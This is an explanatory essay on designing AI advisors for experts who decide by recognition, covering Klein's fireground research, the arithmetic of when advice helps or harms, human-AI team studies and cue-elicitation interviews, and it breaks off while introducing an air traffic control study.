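# Designing AI Advisors for Experts Who Decide by Recognition

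## How experienced people decide under time pressure

An AI advisor is a computer system that informs, recommends or warns while a person makes the decision. Designers build many advisors for people who already know their work well, such as fire officers, pilots, emergency doctors and naval commanders. Naturalistic decision making is the study of how experienced people decide in real settings, with time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) traces the field's growth to 1985, when the US Army Research Institute began funding field studies after training and decision aids based on mathematical decision theory had disappointed the Army. Gary Klein, a psychologist whose company carried out several of those studies, developed one of the field's best-known models.

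The theory that had disappointed the Army treats a decision as a comparison. A person lists the options, scores each on every dimension that matters, such as risk, speed and cost, and takes the one with the highest total. Experts under time pressure rarely decide this way. They usually recognize the situation as a familiar type, think of the action that goes with it, and act. A ranked list of scored options is an obvious design for an advisor because computers are good at scoring and ranking, but it suits people who are comparing options. By the time the list appears, experts may well have a first answer, meaning the decision an expert reaches, or would reach, before seeing the advice. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a paper on AI information in complex decisions, suggests this is one reason recommendations can fail to influence experts, especially when they arrive as a second opinion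 on a judgment already formed.

### The recognition-primed decision model

In Klein's recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, an expert sees a situation as familiar, recalls a typical action, checks it by imagining how it would go, and acts. Klein (2008) describes the experience behind this process as a repertoire of patterns. The model has three forms, which differ in how much the expert must work out before acting.

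In a simple match, recognising the type of situation is nearly the whole decision. It tells the expert which goals are realistic, which action is typical, which cues (the features used to recognise the situation) to watch, and what to expect next if the reading is correct. These expectations are called expectancies. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander saw no smoke at the front, walked round the side, and saw through a basement window that the laundry chute was alight. He took it for a young fire climbing a vertical shaft. His goal was to put it out, the cue to watch was how far up the chute it had got, and he expected his crews to get above it in time, so he sent hoses to the first and second floors. The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. Back at the front, he saw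 smoke coming from under the eaves. He now judged that the whole building was involved, and his goal became getting people out. The front staircase, which had meant little to him a few minutes before, now needed watching because it was the escape route. He called for a second unit, and everyone got out, though the building burned. He did not weigh one plan against another at either moment. A fixed display of "important" facts would have served him badly either before or after he saw the smoke, because different facts mattered once he recognised a different type of fire.

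Experts turn to diagnosis when a situation does not develop as they expected, or when they do not recognize it in the first place. One strategy is to build a story that accounts for the evidence and, where there are rival explanations, to build one for each and keep the most plausible. Sometimes the failed expectation is enough reason to act without a diagnosis. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes an officer who led his crew into a burning house and turned a hose on what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back. The water did not have the expected effect. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting intensely hot and very quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but the paper's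 explanation is that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

Mental simulation means imagining how an action would unfold, to see whether it would work in the situation at hand. Experts simulate one option at a time. For example, in a rescue from the same study, a woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, semi-conscious, on the metal supports of a road sign, where two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander needed a way to secure her.

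- The standard tool was a Kingsley harness, which snaps on from the front, and she was lying face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He imagined fastening it from behind and judged that it would strain her back. He dropped it.
- A Howd strap, the other standard tool, also attaches from the front, and he dropped that too.
- He tried to think of another way to use the strap, and found none simple enough to talk his crew through.
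- He thought of a ladder belt, with which firefighters clip themselves to a ladder. It goes on from behind and has a single buckle. He ordered it up, less than a minute after arriving.

The commander judged each option before the next one came to mind. The economist Herbert Simon called stopping at the first option that works "satisficing", and it can mean missing a better one. The commander chose a ladder belt, which fits sturdy people in heavy coats. The woman was slender, slipped through the belt, and fell, luckily into the arms of a ladder crew waiting below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Rope was no longer a main rescue tool, and he hadn't thought of it. An advisor that mentioned rope during the minute he spent deciding might have helped him, while a scored ranking of the harnesses he had already ruled out would have used up part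 of that minute.

### What the fireground interviews found

The 1988 report covers interviews with 26 commanders who had a mean of 23 years' experience, none with fewer than 12. They described 32 incidents, chosen because they were difficult or unusual, which the interviewers divided into 156 decision points, moments when the commander could have done something else. The researchers expected time pressure to limit the commanders to comparing just two options. They thought this was a radical guess, but it overstated how much the commanders compared options. Commanders estimated that they had made 78% of the decisions in under a minute, and most of them did not feel that they had been deciding anything. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, which comes from Klein's present company, describes a fire chief who began his interview by saying that he did not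 make decisions.

The counts below separate out one fire, at an oil pumping station, that was unlike all the others.

| How the commander reached the decision | Oil-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and its typical action | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

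Recognition accounts for 81% of the decision points and comparison for 11.5%. (Klein and colleagues count 16 comparisons in their discussion, which is slightly inconsistent with that percentage but doesn't affect the conclusion.) Even when commanders compared options, none of them followed the textbook procedure of working through a full set of criteria. They chose on one overriding dimension, usually safety or time. For example, one commander had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned. He could use what was left of the staircase or bring in a hand ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer.

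The commanders lost their advantage at the oil station, where a storage tank had ruptured in midwinter and the oil had caught fire. Flames rose over 50 feet, and the site had no water and very little foam. The companies, from six small towns, had never seen anything like it. They stumbled around for two days, argued over each step, and took the third day off to plan. The fire was contained after a week, largely thanks to outside consultants who had dealt with fires of that size and knew at once what to do. The experience that matters is therefore experience of the kind of situation at hand, and a veteran can be a novice in an unfamiliar one. ShadowBox Training attributes most of the exceptions to deciding by recognition to this incident, but it supplied only 12 of the 29.

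Later studies gave lower figures. In one, Klein's group compared expert fireground commanders with novices. The experts decided by recognition at 58% of 48 decision points and the novices at 46% of 33, according to a table in Klein's chapter of the 1993 volume. The coding rule worked against the model, because coders classed a decision as analytical if there was any sign that the commander had compared two or more options, even in an attempt soon abandoned. The same table lists recognition rates of 51% for managers of forest fires, 60% for design engineers under no particular time pressure, and 42% for tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training.

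Part of the drop from 80% comes from which decisions each study counted. The first study counted every decision point, including trivial ones, while the expert-novice study counted only non-routine command decisions, the kind for which people would want an advisor. Forest-fire managers used recognition for 56% of decisions about fighting the fire but only 39% of organisational ones, such as whether to relieve someone of command. It is therefore too strong to say that experts do not compare options. Most of these groups used recognition at more than half of their decision points, but designers should expect experts to make a substantial minority of hard decisions in some other way.

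### How good the first option is

Stopping at the first workable option makes sense only if the first options are good. Chess is a convenient way to check this because someone other than the player can grade the moves. Klein reports a test in which 16 skilled players thought aloud over four difficult positions while researchers recorded the first move each player mentioned. Panels of grandmasters had already graded the positions and given points to 20 of the 124 legal moves, about one in six. Of the 64 first moves, 41, or nearly two thirds, were among the moves with points. The players' first ideas were far better than chance, but the grandmasters found 23 of the 64 unacceptable, so the result supports at most the claim that a skilled player's first idea is usually workable.

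Research is less clear on how skilled a person has to be for their first idea to tend to be their best. In 2022 a team led by Zoltán Medvegy studied 34 chess players, including grandmasters, and found that move quality fell from the first move a player thought of to the second and third. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the exercise with 92 weaker players from the German Chess Association's mailing list. Players had 15 seconds for a first move, 45 seconds to add others, and four minutes to choose the best. Expert graders' ratings of the first moves were not statistically significantly higher than their ratings of the later ones.

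The 2026 result is consistent with the older test because the two measure different things. Klein's test compared players' first moves with all the legal moves on the board, most of them poor, while Raab and colleagues compared each player's first idea with the same player's other ideas. The studies suggest that a grandmaster's second idea is usually worse than the first. An ordinary tournament player's second idea is about as good as the first, so stopping early saves that player time but doesn't improve the move. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to decisions in a burning building, because a chess position doesn't change while the player thinks, and the player can see all of it.

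### When recognition fits and when comparison does

In his 1997 report, Klein listed, as informed speculation, the conditions that favour recognition and those that favour comparing options. Time pressure, an experienced decision maker, changing conditions and ill-defined goals favour recognition. Comparison suits decisions that somebody will have to justify to others, conflicts between people with different priorities, problems that take a lot of computation, and cases that call for the best option rather than a workable one. His example of a decision suited to comparison is the Denver police's choice of a type of bullet, where there was time, conditions were stable, and officers and citizens had different priorities. In the 1993 chapter he adds that people lean towards comparison when the data are abstract, in letters and numbers, and towards recognition when they can see or hear what is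 happening.

One job can call for both recognition and analysis. In Klein's example of planning a battle, writing the order needs speed, and too much analysis spoils it. Anticipating the enemy's actions means looking for the worst case, and relying on recognition there can lead to tunnel vision and self-deception. An advisor might reasonably stay out of the commander's way during the first task and lay out alternatives during the second. Whether an expert's recognition deserves trust depends on what that person has had the chance to learn.

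### Weaknesses of the evidence

Most of the fireground evidence is what commanders remembered and chose to tell. Of the 32 incidents in the 1988 report, 13 had happened more than a year before the interview, and four of those more than five years before. To avoid leading the commanders, the interviewers asked first about rules and deliberation, and turned to other explanations only when they found none. The definition of a decision point is a less visible problem. Commanders often could not name any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a novice might foolishly have tried, or suggested something themselves, and counted the moment as a decision point if at least two options existed. A moment at which only a novice would have hesitated is almost bound to be classified as recognition, so the 81% figure for recognition depends partly on how many such moments were counted.

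The people who did the coding also built the model from the results. In the first study they reread one another's work but had no formal check on whether two coders would agree. Later work by the group found good agreement, between 87% and 94%, but coders who share a scheme can agree and still be wrong about what a commander was thinking. Klein and colleagues declined to present their data as "firm evidence" for the model. Other teams have since reported, in studies that rely less on memory, that comparison was rare among airline crews in a simulator, British Army officers on exercises and Navy electronic warfare technicians.

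Michael Doherty, a laboratory psychologist whom the editors of the 1993 volume invited to criticise it, went further. He argued that a commander who reports thinking of only one way to put out a fire may still have weighed others, because the weighing may happen quickly and below awareness, much as people sort through all the faces they know when they recognise one. Klein had conceded that he could not rule this out, but he replied that the burden of proof lay with those who believed in the hidden comparison, and that people could hardly carry out such an analysis in under a minute. The dispute matters less for design than for psychology, because even if experts do compare options too fast to notice, they have no conscious step in which to use a list on a screen.

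Doherty's other main complaint, which matters more to anyone building an advisor, is that naturalistic research does not define what counts as an error. Klein says openly that the field treats experts' strategies as the standard because the tasks it studies have no right answer. The 1988 study was meant to describe how commanders decided, not to judge whether they were correct. In a case from the 1993 volume, an Israeli general had to judge the intentions of a Libyan airliner over Israeli-held territory in 1973. It seemed about to land, then fled west. He tried to imagine an honest pilot doing this, could not, and had the aircraft forced down. It was a passenger flight that had lost its way, and more than a hundred people died. Klein comments that even in retrospect it is hard to specify a better strategy. That may be true, but the general's conclusion was wrong, and a method that treats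 experts' strategies as the standard cannot identify that mistake.

The fireground study did not include a decision aid. Klein and colleagues predicted that aids that offer options would go unused under time pressure or make performance worse, and that aids that help people understand the situation would improve it. They offered both as hypotheses for others to test.

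## When an advisor can improve on the expert's first answer

An advisor improves a decision only when the expert's first answer is wrong, the advisor's is right, and the expert switches. So a designer needs to know how good first answers are in the job at hand. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed, studied when to trust such answers. They expected to disagree on many points, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* gives an answer that both could defend.

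### When to trust a first answer

Recognition produces good answers under two conditions. The situation must offer cues that reliably predict what will happen next or what an action will lead to, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Buildings usually show signs before they collapse, and infants usually show signs of an infection before it becomes obvious, so fire commanders and nurses can learn to recognize them. A share trader lacks such cues because the current price already reflects any public information that would predict future prices. Cues can be reliable without making outcomes certain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their bets pay off more often than a novice's.

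Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

A designer can turn all this into questions about a job:

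- Does anything the expert can perceive in time go reliably with how things turn out?
- How soon, and how plainly, does the expert learn whether a decision was right?
- How many cases of this particular kind has this expert handled?
- Can the expert's own action produce the outcome that seems to confirm the judgment, or hide the one that would refute it? A commander who pulls a crew out of a building that then stays up learns little about whether the crew had to leave.

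Asking experts how sure they feel does not answer any of these questions. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the information is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make a person very confident.

The same person is often expert at some decisions and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors can be expert on accounts receivable and much weaker on signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. An emergency doctor sees within minutes whether a blocked airway has cleared, but may never find out what happened to a patient she sent home. The commanders at the oil-station fire were experts only on other kinds of fire.

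A designer should assess each kind of decision separately rather than rely on seniority. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones. But when Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks, none of years of experience, subspecialty or familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would gain. Both findings can be true, because a difference between group averages may be of little use for predicting how advice will affect one person.

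### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no decision

Suppose a decision has two possible answers, such as whether to evacuate a building. The expert reaches a first answer and then sees the advisor's. If the two agree, assume that the expert keeps the answer, right or wrong. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the advice can do two things. It can lead to a helpful switch, in which the expert drops a wrong first answer for correct advice, or to a harmful switch, in which the expert drops a correct first answer for wrong advice. The gain in accuracy over the expert alone is therefore:

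gain = P(expert wrong, advisor right) × helpful switch rate − P(expert right, advisor wrong) × harmful switch rate

Each switch rate is the share of the relevant disagreements in which the expert switches answers. Designers have to measure both rates by testing the expert and advisor together.

An accuracy of 85% is a realistic starting point for a hard job. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, put doctors' diagnostic error rate at around 15% in many areas of medicine, compared with 1–2% in visual specialties such as radiology. If expert and advisor are both right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the expert is wrong and the advisor right in 0.15 × 0.85 = 12.75% of cases, and the reverse happens equally often. If the expert switches to the advisor's answer in 40% of the first group (the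 helpful switch rate) and 20% of the second (the harmful switch rate), the expert's accuracy rises by 5.1 − 2.55, or about 2.6 percentage points. The table applies the same switch rates to other pairs of accuracies.

| Expert and advisor | Expert wrong, advisor right | Expert right, advisor wrong | Gain (points) | Expert with advice | Advisor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 85% accurate, independent errors | 12.75% | 12.75% | +2.6 | 87.6% | 85% |
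| Expert 85%, advisor 95%, independent errors | 14.25% | 4.25% | +4.9 | 89.9% | 95% |
| Both 85%, and both wrong together in 10% of cases | 5% | 5% | +1.0 | 86.0% | 85% |
| Expert 98.5%, advisor 85%, independent errors | 1.3% | 14.8% | −2.4 | 96.1% | 85% |

If an expert is as likely to switch to the advisor's answer when it is wrong as when it is right, the gain in accuracy is that switch rate multiplied by the difference between the advisor's accuracy and the expert's. When the two are equally accurate, the gain is zero, however often the expert takes the advice. An equally accurate advisor therefore helps only if the expert can tell good advice from bad.

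The more accurate advisor raises the gain to about 4.9 points, but it is also harder to beat, and the expert with advice is now about five points worse than the advisor alone. With a harmful switch rate of 20%, the expert would have to accept correct advice in more than 76% of helpful opportunities to beat the advisor. The last row shows the risk of building for people who are already excellent. When the expert is right 98.5% of the time, an advisor that is right 85% of the time has very few errors to correct and many correct answers it could make wrong.

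Correlated errors shrink the gain because the expert and advisor disagree less often. If their errors are independent, the expert and advisor in the first row are both wrong in only 2.25% of cases, so an expert who always knew when to switch would be right in 97.75%. If they are both wrong in 10% of cases, that expert would be right in only 90%. Designers should expect some correlation, because the expert and advisor often work from the same readings and, as Sokol and colleagues point out, developers mostly train predictive models to imitate human decisions.

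An advisor's agreement can do harm when the expert takes it as independent confirmation. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model an expert who treats the advisor's answer as independent evidence even when both have used the same facts. A physician might add a test result to an AI risk estimate that already includes it, and so count the result twice. In their model, whether advice helps depends on how much of the advisor's information the expert already has. With little overlap, advice helps even an expert who double-counts. With moderate overlap, a weak advisor makes decisions worse, and advice helps only once the advisor is considerably stronger. With high overlap, advice is never the best choice, and the best arrangement switches directly from the expert alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. These results are theoretical, but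 they give a designer a reason to prefer an advisor that supplies facts the expert lacks, even if another advisor performs better on its own.

The formula omits the time it takes to read advice and the fact that some errors do more harm than others. In the first row, reading 10,000 pieces of advice leads to 765 changed answers and a net 255 more correct ones. That may not be worth the time for a commander with less than a minute to act. The advice would also do more harm than good overall if a harmful switch did more than twice as much harm as a helpful one prevented, as it might if the harmful switch were to keep a crew inside.

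### How clinicians switch in practice

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) tabulates seven studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw AI advice and then gave a final answer. The counts imply helpful switch rates between 16% and 81%, and harmful ones between 9% and 36%. In every study, the helpful rate was higher than the harmful rate and the clinicians' accuracy improved. Their final answers were more accurate than the advisor's in only three studies.

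Campagner and colleagues prove a condition for an expert's final decisions to be more accurate than both the expert's first answers and the advisor's, assuming that people never abandon an answer the advisor shares. When the two disagree, the final decisions that side with the expert must be right more often than wrong, and so must those that side with the advisor. In the four studies where clinicians failed to beat the advisor, the advisor was more accurate than the clinicians' first answers, and clinicians too often kept their own answers when the advisor disagreed. Campagner and colleagues call this a dominance trap and suggest that a strong advisor makes people less willing to correct it.

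The studies' own counts point to underreliance, the rejection of correct advice, as the main cause instead. In those four studies, clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis for wrong advice in only 9–15% of the cases where they could have, but they rejected correct advice in 59–84%. In the study of bleeding risk on colonoscopy videos, clinicians alone were right 73% of the time, the advisor 83%, and clinicians with advice 78%. In 649 of the 1,025 ratings where the clinician was wrong and the advisor right, the clinician kept the wrong answer.

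The two studies with the highest helpful switch rates were also the only two that used real AI systems. In the other five, researchers simulated the advice, so the clinicians' reluctance to switch may be a poor guide to how they would treat a tool they had come to know. All seven used stored scans, traces and video clips, which put less pressure on a clinician than a patient who is getting worse does.

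Errors also overlapped strongly in the largest study with a real advisor, in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of colorectal lesions. The endoscopist's first answer and the advisor's answer were both wrong in 13.0% of the diagnoses, about twice the 6.3% expected if their errors were independent. The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, although the advisor was right only 73% of the time, because they accepted 77% of the correct advice that contradicted them but 36% of the wrong advice.

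### Teams against the better partner alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern in 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with AI that classified or predicted. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When the humans were better than the AI, the combination did better than the humans alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

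One set of experiments in the review used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. That is plausible, but the formula explains part of the pattern without it, because an advisor that is much more accurate than a person leaves fewer errors for the person to catch.

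The successor to that review covers generative AI and shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, read and code the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Results varied enormously between studies, and the team's checks on the agents' work were small. Neither review gives a separate figure for experts under time pressure.

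Which of these averages matters to a designer depends on whether a person must make the decision. If law, safety or the physical nature of the work requires a person to decide, the useful comparison is with that person unaided, and the evidence for AI is good. If the system could act alone, the useful comparison is with whichever of the human and the AI does better alone, and most advisors in these experiments did not improve on that. Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2026 that dividing the work between human and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, though they treat this as something to test in future experiments. For example, an advisor could watch for one thing while the expert attends to everything else.

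The clinical evidence is more limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. In two of them, clinicians with language models scored 4.9 points higher on diagnosis and management, but the expected effect in a new setting ranged from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Three studies that measured time found no overall saving.

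Human and machine knowledge is often complementary. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses on more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed human and AI answers beat groups of only humans or only AIs, because the two made different errors that cancelled out. In experiments with advice, much of the benefit is lost when one person has to decide whether to switch answers, and pooling avoids that step. When a hospital has an hour to spare, collecting several independent answers may therefore be better than giving one doctor an advisor.

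### Letting the system decide alone

Where the AI is much better than the expert, the arithmetic suggests taking the expert out of the decision. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel et al., 2026) makes that case for the cognitive parts of medicine, such as diagnosis and choosing tests. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, against 76% for physicians using it, in one comparison from the article reported in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians in 37%. Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, so the accuracy gap on such tests is probably larger now. Two of the article's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion, since one heads an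 AI clinic company and the other has invested in it, but this does not change the scores.

Nearly all of those scores come from written cases and simulated encounters, in which somebody has already gathered the relevant facts. Gathering them is much of the expert's work at a fire or a bedside. In *AI sees data. Clinicians see people*, Ackerson (2026) recalls working in a neurological intensive care unit, where more than once a patient's scans, coma score and other data showed no change but she felt that something was wrong. She acted on the feeling, and says that deferring to the data would have led to a different outcome. An advisor with only the data could not have known what she knew. But she does not count the times when such a feeling was wrong, and a person who overrides a good system on every strong feeling will do worse than the system.

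The psychologist Paul Meehl illustrated the general problem in the 1950s with a formula that correctly predicts, week after week, that a man will go to the cinema. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule it. But people also see exceptions where there are none. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between statistical methods and professionals, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The statistical methods won 63, roughly tied 65 and lost 8. The possibility of a rare case therefore justifies keeping an expert in the decision only if the expert recognises real exceptions more often than they imagine them, which is the same condition that Campagner and colleagues derive.

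Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to clearly outperform people in two kinds of setting. When cues are weak, a formula uses them more consistently than people do. When cues are so reliable that the work is almost routine, people make mistakes because their attention lapses. Kahneman and Klein give approving personal loans and running airport trains as examples. An algorithm also needs the right inputs, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify its cost, and conditions that will not soon make it obsolete. Emergencies often lack similar cases and stable conditions. Even when an algorithm meets these requirements, Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise it, though they note that supervisors tend to become passive.

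### Choosing what to build

The choices in the table below follow from the conditions and the arithmetic, but no trial has compared them all. A situation display shows what is happening, while a recommender names an action. Because an expert's skill can vary across the decisions in a job, one job may need more than one row.

| What the expert is like on this decision | What the system can do | What to build |
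|---|---|---|
| Chooses well once the situation is clear, but the facts arrive late, scattered or out of sight | Gathers those facts and shows them in time | Situation display |
| Often wrong, because cues are weak or practice is rare, and has time to weigh advice | Gives more accurate answers on the same cases, and makes different errors | Recommender |
| Nearly always right, apart from lapses or one known kind of miss | Detects that miss with few false alarms | Warning system that stays silent otherwise |
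| Reliably right, or has to act before any advice could register | Works from the same information and is no more accurate | Nothing |
| Often wrong, and rejects correct advice more often than wrong advice | Is much more accurate, receives all the relevant facts, and works in stable conditions with measurable outcomes | A system that decides alone, under supervision |

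## Finding the cues experts use, with a Navy display as the worked case

Any of these systems has to work with the facts that matter to the expert, but experts have trouble listing them. Klein (2011), in *Insight*, recalls asking a fire commander how he knew what to do. The commander said he just followed procedures, but when Klein asked to see the manual, he said there wasn't one. Methods for drawing out this kind of knowledge are called cognitive task analysis. One of the most widely used is the Critical Decision Method, an interview about a single real event.

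### The Critical Decision Method

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco developed the method during their fireground research, according to *Critical Decision Method*, a page on Gary Klein's website. The interviewer takes the expert back through the same event several times, asking different questions each time. *Use of the Critical Decision Method to Elicit Expert Knowledge* (Hoffman, 1998) calls this "multiple-pass event retrospection". The passes run roughly as follows.

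1. The expert chooses an incident that was hard or unusual and that they handled themselves. Klein's team soon stopped asking about "decisions", which commanders denied making, and asked for tough cases instead, including ones the commander might now handle differently.
2. The expert tells the story. The interviewer tells it back, and together they put the events in order and estimate the time between them. This often exposes gaps, such as an order that came before the news that supposedly prompted it.
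3. They mark the decision points in the story.
4. At each decision point the interviewer asks about the expert's cues, expectancies and goals, and whether the expert considered any other action.
5. The interviewer asks what a novice would have done or missed at the same moment, and what the expert would have done if some fact had been different.

The novice question can uncover a decision that the expert did not notice making, along with its goal, the cues behind it and its exceptions. In *Insight*, Klein describes a commander who saw smoke at the back of a one-family house, took it for a kitchen fire, and sent a crew in through the house with a hose. The commander insisted there had been nothing to decide. Klein asked why he had put people inside a burning building when they could have broken a back window and sprayed the fire from outside. The commander explained that water from outside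 would push the fire further into the house, while a crew inside would drive it out. He would attack from outside only if something complicated matters, such as another house close enough to catch fire.

Each kind of answer has a different use in design. The cues are candidates for display. The expectancies show where a system could alert the expert that events are not going as expected. A change of goal, like the one in the apartment fire, is a reason to change the display. Novices' errors suggest what to warn about, although veterans may find such warnings a nuisance.

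Klein notes in his 1997 report that most forms of cognitive task analysis take a lot of labour and need carefully trained interviewers. Asking experts for unusual cases also gives a skewed sample of the job. In *Sources of Power*, Klein (1998) admits that his team was asking firefighters for their best stories, the ones they told everyone back at the station. An advisor built only from such stories could fit the dramatic cases well but get in the way on an ordinary shift, so a designer also needs to watch some ordinary work.

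### Turning an interview into design requirements

Klein calls a job's critical or difficult judgments its decision requirements. Analysts usually record them in a table, along with why each judgment is hard and which cues and strategies experts use to make it. The house fire in which an officer pulled his crew out just before the floor collapsed is a small example.

*Sources of Power* describes what he expected. The house had one storey, the fire seemed to be in the kitchen at the back, and he did not suspect there was a basement. A small kitchen fire should have shrunk when the crew sprayed it, and it should not have made the living room so hot. A fire that hot should also have been loud. But the fire was in the basement, so the water could not reach it, the heat rose through the floor, and the floor muffled the noise.

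| | Where is the fire? | Should the crew stay inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is hard | Flames show in the kitchen, nobody knows about the basement, and the floor muffles the noise | The house looks ordinary and nothing shows that the floor is weakening |
| Cues | Effect of the water, heat in the living room, noise | The same three, and the fact that they do not fit together |
| Expectancies | The flames shrink under water; the living room is only moderately hot; a very hot fire is loud | A second attempt with the hose works better than the first |
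| Typical action | Attack the kitchen fire from inside | If the signs do not fit, get everyone out and then work out why |
| Common error | Decide that the fire needs more water | Wait for an explanation before leaving |

Klein's account does not list common errors, so the last row is an inference. In a real project, that row would come from the novice question and interviews with several officers.

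As the table shows, a list of readings would not have been enough. Klein points out that the officer was reacting partly to things that did not happen. The flames did not die down, and the noise was missing. A display can show that something is missing only if it also shows what should be there. For this fire, an advisor might plot the room's temperature over time and mark when the hose opened, to show that the water had made no difference. A reading of the floor's temperature would have given the officer the fact he lacked. An advisor that classified the event as a kitchen fire and recommended an attack from inside would have repeated his mistake.

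Klein's 1997 report describes a redesign of the screens used by weapons directors, who guide fighters from AWACS radar aircraft. He and his colleagues identified the directors' decision requirements and designed the new screens to meet them. After four and a half hours of practice, the directors performed about 20% better on the new screens than on their regular ones, which they had used for more than 1,000 hours. Klein helped design the new interface, and his summary does not separate the benefit of the cue analysis from that of a generally better layout. The gain is still impressive, because users who know an old system that well usually do worse on a new one at first.

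### When experts are wrong about their own cues

The officer in the house fire could identify the cues he had used when someone questioned him closely, but other experts identify the wrong ones. *Sources of Power* describes such a case. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was guarding a small force about 20 miles off Kuwait when its radar picked up a contact coming from the coast. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, in charge of air defence, believed almost at once that it was an Iraqi Silkworm missile.

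It could easily have been an American A-6 returning from a bombing run. The two looked the same size on radar and flew at about the same speed. The A-6 pilots had been taking shortcuts over the missile site, often with their own radar and identification equipment switched off. Altitude was the only remaining way to tell them apart. A Silkworm flew at about 1,000 feet and an A-6 at 2,000 to 3,000, but the ship's search radars did not measure height, and another radar took 44 seconds to give a figure. Riley waited for the figure and then fired. For the next four hours the crew did not know whether they had shot down an American aircraft. They had destroyed a missile, but Riley could not explain how he had recognised it in the first few seconds, and he had come to believe it was extrasensory perception.

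When Klein's team interviewed Riley in 1993, he said that the contact had seemed to accelerate as it left the coast. The team found that he could not have seen this, because detecting acceleration on a radar screen takes at least three sweeps and he had made up his mind by the second. The recording also showed no acceleration. Rob Ellis, of Britain's Defence Research Agency, worked out a better explanation. Radar echoes from the land hide a low object for longer than a high one, so the missile first became visible farther from the shore than the A-6s usually did. It therefore seemed to have covered a long distance very quickly before moving at normal speed, and Riley perceived this as acceleration.

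A designer who relied on Riley's own account might have built an acceleration gauge, which would have shown nothing unusual. Ellis's explanation instead suggests a display that marks how far offshore each contact first appears and compares that distance with the usual one for friendly aircraft. Ellis worked backwards from a recording, so his explanation is still a hypothesis, but a radar trial could test it.

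Riley also had a reason to expect an attack. He had imagined himself as an Iraqi missile operator, concluded that this was the time to fire, and warned his crew about an hour beforehand. Because he expected a missile, he might have been just as sure if the contact had been an A-6, and nobody would tell that story as an example of expertise. An analyst who collects only successes cannot tell whether the expert used a good cue or happened to expect the right thing. Klein himself advises treating what experts report as a source of ideas and hypotheses, because memory and introspection distort it. That means checking each reported cue against recordings, where they exist, and against cases in which experts were wrong.

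### Replaying the work to air traffic controllers

One way to rely less on experts' memory is to record them at work and have them explain the recording soon afterwards. Meyer, Boonsong and colleagues did this in *Mapping the Decision-Making Process of Conflict Detection and Resolution in En-Route Control* with 13 Swedish en-route controllers, who keep aircraft apart as they fly between airports. The controllers had almost 17 years of experience on average. Each handled a short simulated conflict while a camera system tracked their eyes. They then watched a video of their own screen, with a marker showing where they had looked, and explained what they had been doing and why.

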